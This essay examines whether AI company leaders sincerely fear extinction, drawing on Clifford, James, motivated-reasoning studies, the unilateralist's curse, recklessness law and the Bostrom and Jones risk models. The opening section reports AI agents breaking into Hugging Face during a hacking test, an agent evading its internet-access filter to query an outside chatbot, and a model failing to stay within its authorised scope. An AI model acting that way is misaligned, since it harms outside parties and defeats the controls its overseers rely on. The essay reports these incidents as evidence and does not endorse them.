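The builders have sometimes stopped work, though this slows them in a race they say they must not lose. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it then began a two-week pause in the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations, stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

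OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around the filter on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could use software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It set no date for resuming. About a week later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

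A company that regarded every danger as sales talk would have had little reason to do any of this, so the pauses are strong evidence against that hypothesis. They are weaker evidence of concern about extinction, because ordinary business reasons could also explain them. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, and any business in that position would fear lawsuits, regulators and lost customers. A model that exceeds its authority is also a defective product, whether or not it could cause extinction. The pauses also came only after incidents had happened, and two weeks was a modest sacrifice.

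Giving up a flagship release is more expensive, particularly for a company preparing to sell shares. Failure to stay within authorised limits is also a small version of the loss of control that the builders describe. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore evidence that the fear of losing control is sincere, but only moderate evidence, because ordinary commercial caution would also have been a reason to shelve it.

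Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, however the courts rule. The refusal shows that the company's leaders will lose business over a stated principle, but it is little evidence of whether they mean what they say about extinction. In the same month, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause development when its safeguards fall short.

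### Executives and researchers

Most of the executives who warn of extinction probably do regard it as a real possibility. Musk and Altman said so before they had an AI company to promote, and employees who could have stayed quiet report private fear among their leaders. But the evidence does not confirm the percentages executives give. The emails, the filing and the pauses would fit a private estimate of 2 percent as well as one of 25, so some executives may be exaggerating or understating the danger they see.

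The case for sincerity also varies from person to person. It is strongest for Amodei, whose senior staff confirm the fear and whose company has accepted losses on principle. For Altman it rests mainly on the 2015 post and OpenAI's recent pauses, because former colleagues have testified that his word is unreliable. Musk has repeated the warning for twelve years while building the technology and renting computers to a rival, which is consistent with both being afraid and wanting to win. The trial, the filing and the resignations reveal almost nothing about Hassabis, so outsiders must judge his sincerity from his public statements.

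The executives have staked enormous sums on AI being powerful. They may believe just as sincerely that ordinary people will share in the benefits, but the main evidence that they do is their own word.

There is stronger evidence that researchers believe in the danger than that they believe in the benefits. Those who have resigned or spoken against their employer's interest almost certainly mean what they say. It is uncertain how far they represent their colleagues, because Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, most of whom have said nothing in public, and many of the public statements come from safety specialists. The July letter suggests that the concern extends well beyond those specialists, but a person can sign a request for a slower pace without expecting extinction. Researchers rarely have to sell the promised cures and abundance, and they seldom discuss them in the statements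 that reach the press. Hubinger's decision to stay at Anthropic is equally consistent with believing that AI will be wonderful and with believing that someone careful ought to be involved in building it.

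## If they are sincere, are they less to blame?

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. The ship was never very well built and has often needed repairs. The owner has doubts, and thinks that perhaps he ought to pay for an overhaul. But he talks himself out of it, telling himself that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will surely protect families looking for a better life, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe by the time it sails, but it sinks in mid-ocean and he collects the insurance.

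Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because he had "no right to believe", on the evidence before him, that the ship was safe. He reached that belief by knowingly stifling his doubts. Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely, and argues that the owner is just as guilty, even though nobody finds him out, because an act is right or wrong at the time someone does it.

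One might object that the owner did wrong by sending the ship to sea, and that what he believes is his own business. Clifford partly agrees, since a man who cannot help feeling certain can still have the ship inspected before he risks other people's lives. But Clifford doubts that anyone who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, can investigate it fairly. He concludes that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In January 1877 The Spectator complained that the shipowner was a poor illustration of the wickedness of credulity. That seems right, since the owner had money at stake and suppressed specific doubts. Condemning him for that requires only a narrower rule than Clifford's, that people who put others' lives at risk owe them a fair inquiry.

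A builder who trusts that alignment will be solved in time is like the shipowner if heSuppressed his doubts to get that trust. Arguing that earlier models caused no catastrophe is like arguing that the ship is safe because its earlier voyages were. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that past models were mostly not capable enough to seriously challenge the companies' safety tests.

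Many builders, however, have expressed doubts publicly. Amodei puts the chance that things go really badly at 25 percent, so he differs from Clifford's shipowner, who convinced himself that his ship was safe. Clifford also allows people to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, because they learn from the results. So he would not condemn a builder merely for acting under uncertainty. But that reason fails when a mistake could kill everyone who might learn from it.

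An honest inquiry can also end without a clear answer. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test in July 1945, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their report found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead without igniting the atmosphere. Unlike Clifford's shipowner, the physicists had investigated the risk, but on Clifford's reasoning the good outcome does not show that they had investigated it thoroughly enough.

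### James's reply

In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James defends believing ahead of the evidence when a choice between two beliefs is live, forced and momentous, and evidence cannot settle it. A choice is live if both beliefs seem possible to the person, forced if there is no way to avoid choosing, and momentous if the opportunity is unique or the stake is large. In such cases, he says, our feelings may decide, and must, because leaving the question open is also a choice and can also lose us the truth. He thinks Clifford cares too much about avoiding error and too little about finding truth.

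His best examples are beliefs that help make themselves true. Someone who expects to be liked behaves in ways that make people like him. A few robbers can loot a train because each passenger fears that nobody else will resist. If the passengers trusted one another to resist together, nobody would try to rob trains.

Alignment fits this pattern in part. Researchers who think the problem can be solved will work on it, which makes a solution more likely. But whether a particular method will control a particular superintelligent system doesn't depend on what anyone believes, any more than the strength of a ship's hull does. James himself says that the facts of physical nature "are what they are quite independently of us", and he recommends suspending judgement about them. The choice is not obviously forced either, since a company could wait for better evidence, unless a rival would build the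 same thing in the meantime.

James also claims only a right to believe "at our own risk". That right does not extend to a builder who stakes the world on alignment, because he is risking everyone else's life as well as his own, while a person who stakes his life on a religious faith is mainly risking his own.

James's train example may even support slowing down. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reports that the limits Amodei proposed in September 2026 depend on industry-wide coordination, and that Altman suggested the leading companies were discussing collective action. Each company would have to trust the others to act at the same time, and James thought this kind of belief could help make itself true.

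### How incentives shape a sincere belief

Few people stifle their doubts as deliberately as the shipowner. Motivated reasoning, or reasoning biased towards a conclusion one has an interest in reaching, often happens without the person noticing. It is hard to study because people usually choose to argue for things they already believe.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, got around this by studying debating competitions, which assign speakers to a side at random. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. After 15 minutes of preparation, and again after the debate, the debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true and that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. Accurate answers improved their chances of a cash prize, which gave them a reason to report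 what they believed.

At the start of the tournaments, the two sides had the same average beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7 percentage points apart, each leaning towards the facts that helped its case. They were also 6 points apart on which side would win in other debates. An hour of hearing the opposing arguments changed these gaps only slightly, to about 5 and 8 points. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no statistically significant effect on either gap. More experienced debaters showed less bias about the facts, but no less about the strength of their side.

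Believing one's own case also seems to help, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher scores. Imperfect Cognitions' *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), by two of the researchers, describes an earlier experiment in which people grew more confident about their intelligence test results when they learned they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well.

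This is good evidence that arguing for a position changes what people sincerely think, because random assignment means the debaters' existing beliefs cannot explain the result. The effect was modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and it hardly showed in how debaters divided money between charities. But the debaters had held their positions for only 15 minutes. The heads of AI companies have argued theirs for years, with fortunes and reputations at stake, so their bias could be much larger. However, they were not randomly assigned to their companies, so we cannot infer from the experiment how much of their confidence comes from their jobs.

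The direction of the bias is also unclear, since builders argue that the technology is promising when they raise money and that it is dangerous when they ask for regulation. Their belief that their own company can be trusted with it is probably the one to suspect most, because claiming this helps them with both audiences.

Having their own money at stake does not protect people from this kind of error. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases of mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of turning mortgages and other loans into investments for sale. If these managers had known in 2004 to 2006 that a crash was coming, they should have sold their houses or at least bought cautiously. On average they did neither, and some groups took on more housing. A summary of the study, *distorted beliefs and financial sector*, mentions wishful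 thinking and groupthink as possible explanations. The data cannot show that pay caused the error, but they show that insiders can bet on a bad product in good faith. The AI companies' enormous spending on computers is therefore evidence of what their executives believe, but little evidence that they are right.

Self-selection would distort the builders' views even if each of them reasoned perfectly. People who expect AI to end in disaster tend not to found AI companies. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, observe more generally that some people lack the means to carry out a project only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed them. Others leave later, as Coxon left Anthropic and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project.

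People who fear AI still start AI companies, though, if they think the world is safer with them building it. In Häggström's summary, distrust of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. People who don't hold this belief rarely end up running such companies, so agreement among those who run them is weak evidence that the belief is true.

### The unilateralist's curse

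Bostrom and colleagues describe a problem that can arise even among people who are honest, unselfish and unbiased. Suppose several agents can each carry out a project that would affect everyone. Each estimates the project's value to the common good and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A harmful project will then happen if even one agent wrongly judges it beneficial, which is more likely the more agents there are. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016) that the winning bidder in an auction may have paid too much.

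In their model, the project has a true value *V*, and each agent's estimate is *V* plus a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that the error is no greater than *x*. If *V* is negative, an agent wrongly judges the project worthwhile with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). If *N* agents make independent errors, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

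If five AI developers each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging a harmful project worthwhile and proceeding, the chance that all five refrain is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The chance that at least one proceeds is therefore about 67 percent. With ten developers, it would be about 89 percent.

The formula assumes that the errors are independent. At the other extreme, the developers all make the same error at the same time:

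| Outcome for five developers, each 20 percent likely to be wrong | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrongly proceeds | 67% | 20% |
| A majority wrongly favours the project | 6% | 20% |
| All five wrongly proceed | 0.03% | 20% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that anyone proceeds, but they also remove the protection of a second opinion. A majority vote among the five developers would cut the chance of a mistake from 67 percent to 6 percent if their errors were independent, but it would change nothing if their errors were identical, because they would in effect have one opinion.

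AI companies probably fall between these extremes. Their researchers read the same papers, move between companies and face similar incentives. If the five developers shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, at least one would wrongly proceed about 44 percent of the time. But shared incentives can push every estimate in the same direction. If this raised each developer's chance of error from 20 to 30 percent, the chance that at least one wrongly proceeds when all five judge independently would rise from 67 to 83 percent.

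The curse also applies to blocking a good project. If a useful pause needed the agreement of all five developers, and each had a 20 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, it would fail 67 percent of the time.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Agents who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the expected excess of projects. They could do this in three ways:

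- **Share evidence.** The agents pool their data and arguments before anyone decides, although they may still disagree afterwards.
- **Demand a larger margin.** Each agent asks what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it worse. In one version of the model, where the projects' true values and the agents' errors both have a standard deviation of 1, two agents should act only on estimates above 0.54, and four only on estimates above 1.
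- **Defer to the group.** Each agent keeps its own opinion but follows the law or a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975.

A vote among the companies able to build superintelligence would leave out everyone who chose not to develop that ability because they thought it dangerous, and the billions of people superintelligence would affect.

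The main objection to the principle is that people who defied the majority have often done much good. Bostrom and colleagues raise the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against it. They concede that the principle might not have improved history overall, and the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The objection is fairly strong for leaks and scientific heresies, but weaker for a project that could cause extinction, because later successes cannot make up for that failure.

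The model does not fit the AI race perfectly, because in it a project has the same value whoever carries it out. Builders deny this when they say that a careful company should build advanced AI first. If they are right, the simple formula does not apply. But several companies separately estimate that they are the careful ones, and the most confident company may just be the one with the largest error.

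A builder can therefore cause a catastrophe without lying, being greedy or reasoning badly, and it would be harsh to blame him for pure bad luck. It is fairer to blame a builder who knows how many others are judging the same question and that many informed people disagree with him, but still gives his own estimate full weight.

### Deception, recklessness and negligence

Suppose an executive privately thinks the risk of extinction is negligible but advertises it to impress investors. He deceives them and any legislator who relies on what he says. He is not consciously gambling with anyone's life, although he may be negligent if he should have seen that the danger was real. An executive who believes his own warnings and builds anyway is honest about the danger, but he knowingly risks people's lives.

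American criminal law has precise terms for this difference. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that many states have drawn on, a person causes a result knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. None of the main builders thinks extinction is that likely. A person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Negligence is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. As McKee explains in *recklessly*, the law usually treats negligence as less serious than recklessness.

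According to a criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, recklessness has a subjective part, that the defendant actually knew of a substantial risk, and an objective part, that a reasonable person would not have taken it. Sincerity works against the builders on the subjective part, because the public warnings that help to clear them of lying also show that they knew of the danger. A chief executive who puts the chance of disaster at 10 or 25 percent cannot claim to be unaware of the risk.

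Their sincere belief in large benefits matters to the second part because a substantial risk may still be justifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the reporter of the Model Penal Code as saying that someone may create even a substantial risk without recklessness when he "seeks to serve a proper purpose". The example is a surgeon, who may rightly perform an operation that could kill the patient. A builder who honestly expects to cure most diseases has such a purpose, unlike one who cares only about his share price. But honest hope is not enough, because the test is what a reasonable person would do.

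Courts also generally treat someone who gets drunk voluntarily and then fails to notice a danger as though he had been reckless, according to *Intoxication, Recklessness, and Negligence* (2012). Clifford's shipowner is similar, because he knowingly put himself in a state where he could no longer see the danger. Ordinary motivated reasoning is less blameworthy, because people seldom choose it. But the debating experiment suggests that people can foresee it, since expert judges at the competitions predicted that debaters would persuade themselves. An executive who knows that his job pushes him towards certain conclusions and never lets an outsider check them is at least negligent.

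Researchers are harder to judge than executives. In October 2026 a column in Zeteo credited Coxon with the moral rigour to stop, and attributed "capitalist nihilism" to people like Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent and stays at Anthropic. The column is too quick to judge Hubinger's work by his beliefs. He leads research meant to make AI safer, so he may be lowering the risk. He may also be helping the company to move faster, or making it look more responsible than it is. He is reckless only if he knows that his work adds to the danger and there is no adequate justification for it.

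Umoh compares this choice to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". Employees who stay have access and influence, and those who leave can speak freely. She adds that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether their dissent is principled or an attempt to clear themselves of blame.

### Häggström's four explanations

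Häggström argues that the leading companies are acting impermissibly, because they keep building more powerful systems without any meaningful guarantee that these will not kill everyone. He then asks why they do it. He rejects ignorance as an explanation, since the leaders have talked about the danger for years, and proposes four others:

- They think that if they don't build it, someone else will. Häggström cites a remark of Altman's from 2019, that "technology happens because it is possible".
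- Each company believes it is important for humanity that it builds superintelligence before the others do.
- The companies have a macho culture of "we can handle it" about solving alignment in time.
- Short-term market and company incentives push them forward.

He thinks all four contribute, and warns that an explanation for a behaviour "is not automatically an excuse for it". He compares the combination of the first and last to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

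The evidence for the four is uneven. The companies' founding histories support the second fairly well. Häggström says that quotations supporting the third and fourth are easy to find, but he gives none, and he admits that speculating about other people's psychology can be uncharitable.

They also differ as excuses. The argument that the technology is inevitable is serious and deserves separate treatment. The wish to get there first is at least a wish to protect people, but every founder who acts on it is relying on his own estimate of how trustworthy he is. Confidence that "we can handle it" is the shipowner's state of mind, and it excuses no one who hasn't earned it by investigation. Commercial pressure may make us more sympathetic to a person who gives in to it, but it doesn't justify the risk to everyone else.

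### When a sincere belief can justify a risk

The best defence of the builders requires them to be reasonable as well as sincere. Nobody could run a hospital or develop a vaccine under a rule against every risk of death, and the benefits that Amodei describes would save an enormous number of lives. A person is not reckless if he has carefully examined both the dangers and the benefits and reasonably concludes that going ahead is better for people than stopping. If the result is a disaster, we might judge that he made a tragic mistake but was not wicked.

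To use this defence, builders would have to examine the benefits as critically as the dangers, because they have at least as strong an interest in believing in the benefits. Amodei was honest in calling his own list of medical advances guesswork, but a guess is a weak reason to accept a risk of extinction. Builders would also have to let people who gain nothing from the answer check their estimates, and say in advance what evidence would make them stop. A company that does these things has a much better claim to good faith than one that only publishes its fears.

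The surgeon's defence also depends on there being no safer treatment. Even enormous benefits would not justify the risk if slower development, or narrower systems designed for medical research, could deliver most of them with much less danger. The builders therefore have to show that building superintelligence now, rather than later and more safely, would bring enough extra benefit to justify the extra risk.

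## Could the gamble be good for people alive today?

For two decades the philosopher Nick Bostrom was among the best-known advocates of reducing existential risk. Yet his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case so far that launching superintelligence fairly soon could be a good bet for people alive today, even if it might well kill them all.

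Bostrom begins by arguing that a world without superintelligence is unsafe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

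Some critics compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a small but growing risk each day of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many years in better health. Accepting a high risk can be sensible for him, depending on how long he would live otherwise and whether a more skilful surgeon might soon be available.

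The patient in this story decides for himself, so the comparison leaves the question of consent open. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting view) and leaves future generations to later work.

### The life-expectancy calculation

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person has 40 years left, roughly the gap between world life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes medicine defeats ageing and everyone permanently has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

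Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Expected remaining life after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This gives *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. At a risk of exactly 97 percent, people could expect 42 more years on average instead of 40, but each person would have a 97 percent chance of getting none.

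The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

*m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) without a launch and *q*₁/*m*₁ after a successful one. The condition is that the second amount, multiplied by the chance of success, is larger than the first.

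*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also works through a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. The condition is then (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk falls to a third. It rises again if life also gets better:

| Average years left after success | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
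| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan falls between the two rows. A person of median age would have about 120 years left, which puts the limit at roughly 67 percent. All these limits are above the 10 to 25 percent probabilities that Amodei and Musk have given for various disasters. So a builder who believes his own forecasts and warnings can claim that the gamble lengthens the average life, compared with never building superintelligence.

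When readers online criticised the 97 percent figure, Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He does not conclude that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model ignores differences between people and treats a person's thousandth year of life as worth as much as their next year. His other models drop some of these simplifications.

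### What waiting buys

Few opponents of a launch today need to argue for never. They can argue for later, when it might be safer. Bostrom's second model allows for this. The risk starts at *p*₀ and safety research reduces it by a fixed fraction *g* every year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. If the launch comes after *t* years, expected remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

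where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive for the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). After that, another year of research no longer makes up for another year of ordinary deaths.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. An immediate launch gives each person a 50 percent chance of reaching the long life. If the world waits 9.4 years, about 21 percent of people die first, but the risk drops to 19 percent, and the chance of reaching the long life rises to about 64 percent. If it waits 20 years, the risk drops to 6 percent, but 39 percent of people die first, and the chance falls back to about 57 percent.

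Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. The first is a discount rate of 3 percent a year, for people who care less about the distant future. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good. The third gives each extra year less value than the one before. These are some of the best delays he reports:

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | Discounting added | Better life added | Diminishing value added | Risk at launch, final version |
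|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None | None | None | 5% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4% |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years | None | 4.4 years | 48% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years | 58% |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

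Long delays make sense mainly when the danger is great and safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, the risk is soon low. If it achieves nothing, more people die during the wait and the risk stays the same, so in the model without discounting an immediate launch is better even at a 95 percent risk.

Bostrom stresses that most of the delays are modest. But in the second row, which is close to the risks some builders have stated, people would wait about a year and then accept an 18 percent chance that everyone dies (last column).

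Discounting has a larger effect than the delays suggest. At 3 percent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth only 33 and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction in the choice between now and never falls from 97 percent to about 44. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to about 72 percent. When life would improve, discounting can also favor hurrying, because impatient people put more value on getting the improvement soon.

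Bostrom models the diminishing value of extra years with a standard formula from economics, in which utility is proportional to years^(1 − γ). The larger γ is, the faster the value of additional years falls. He sets γ at 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life, which makes the value fall slowly. By this formula, and ignoring discounting, a person with 40 years left should accept a coin flip between dying now and living another 103 years. Bostrom says that few people would flip a coin between death and doubling their remaining life, and many would surely refuse this slightly better offer too. If so, the value of extra years falls faster than he assumes, and people should wait longer than the table suggests.

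One could go further and say that about 70 years is a full life, after which more years add little. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best delays significantly longer, but he thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would value a ninth century of life.

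Giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off has the opposite effect and favours an earlier launch. People who are ill or poor have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the ill may not live to see a later, safer attempt. Bostrom makes this argument but does not calculate how much earlier the launch should be. An earlier date also creates a conflict between the old and the young, which is partly about who may decide for whom.

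### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In all these models, safety research is equally productive every year. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists. Researchers could then test that system under confined conditions, instead of studying only its weaker predecessors, and use its abilities in their research. He expects a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns when the easier problems run out.

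In his scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three or four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If the system already exists and the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, the best pause in the first scenario is 1.3 years, which is when the two periods of faster decline end. The pause roughly halves the risk, to about 10 or 26 percent respectively.

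If the system is still some years away, it can be worth hurrying to reach the burst sooner. For example, if the starting risk were 20 percent and the system would normally take five years to build, but the builders could finish it at once, their best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would have. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

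He also considers builders who don't know the true risk and learn about it from tests. They then need a rule for launching the system sooner if it keeps passing and holding it back if it keeps failing. In his eight scenarios, testing improves the expected outcome by at most 3.6 percent. He attributes this small gain partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

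The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed. Bostrom chose the rates of progress to illustrate the idea. The case also depends on being able to study the system safely before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so some of the danger can arrive before release. A plan to race and then stop also works only if the builders are willing to stop just when the product becomes most valuable.

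Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A ban might drive the work to secret programmes or less careful countries, and an exemption for national security might push it into the military. If computer chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ends. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the ban, or never lift it.

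He is more favourable to a leading company voluntarily using its lead to pause for safety work, because this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is currently only a few months long.

These are reasonable warnings, but Bostrom attaches no probabilities to them, so they don't show that a pause would usually do more harm than good. Some of these harms, such as military control and concentrated power, could also result from racing ahead. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he also advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

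### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster economic growth. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024.

In his simple model, society chooses how many years *T* to use a powerful AI. During that time, consumption grows at a rate *g* of 10 percent a year, and each year carries a probability *δ* of 1 percent that the world ends. After *T* years, consumption per person has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance that people have survived is e^(−*δT*). Society should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth the lives it puts at risk.

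To find that point, Jones compares the value of a year of life with a year's consumption. For an average American the first is about $250,000 and the second about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6. It pays to continue while this ratio is below *g*/*δ*, which is 10 in this example. As people get richer the ratio rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for additional money. How fast it rises depends on a parameter that economists also call γ, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

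| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. The ratio has to rise by 4, from 6 to 10, which takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, since e⁴ is about 55. A 1 percent annual risk of extinction adds up to a one-in-three chance over forty years. Jones called this result surprising in *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

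When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. With γ = 2 and today's American consumption set to 1, Jones's formula for well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Well-being is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption. Unlimited wealth would therefore improve life by only a sixth, which could not justify a one-time gamble with more than a 14 percent chance of death (1 − 6/7). For γ = 3, the highest justifiable risk is about 8 percent. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so enough wealth can justify almost any risk.

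The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of γ. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma model*, an online commentary, points out that people's measured γ is around 1.5. With that value, Jones's formula gives about eight years of AI use and a total extinction risk of 8 percent, far below the figure for logarithmic utility. Poorer people should accept more risk, because additional consumption benefits them more. With γ = 2, someone whose consumption starts at half the American average would accept a risk of about 11 percent.

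All these figures also depend on the yearly risk, which Jones says he made up. If the risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below the current ratio of 6, so an average American should not use the AI at all, even under logarithmic utility.

The exception is an AI that also saves lives. Extra years of life, unlike extra goods, do not lose their value as people get richer, and Jones describes them as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If the gamble is taken once instead of every year, he finds that even people with γ = 3 would accept about a 25 percent risk of extinction for an AI that halved death rates, compared with at most 2 percent for growth alone.

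A commenter in the online discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* objects that the model leaves out the real arguments against extinction and so favours risky options too much. The objection has some merit, because in the simple model the benefits of growth last as long as the lives that extinction would prevent, so the length of the future cancels out of the calculation. Anyone who thinks humanity's survival matters for more than the well-being of the people in it will find Jones's limits too high.

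His results still help in judging the builders' promises. They imply that if AI would mainly bring the abundance Altman promises, people in rich countries should accept an extinction risk of a few percent at most, well below the figures Musk has given for annihilation. Anyone who defends the gamble at a risk of 10 or 20 percent has to argue mainly that AI would give people longer and healthier lives.

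### How much depends on a cure for ageing

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch ends ageing for everybody at once, but a delay would not change his simplest result much. If the cure took ten years to arrive, about 22 percent of people would die waiting, yet the limit would fall only from 97 to 96 percent. Even if superintelligence had just a 10 percent chance of ending ageing, and otherwise left lifespans as they are, the limit would be 77 percent, because that small chance of a very long life would raise average remaining life after a successful launch to 176 years.

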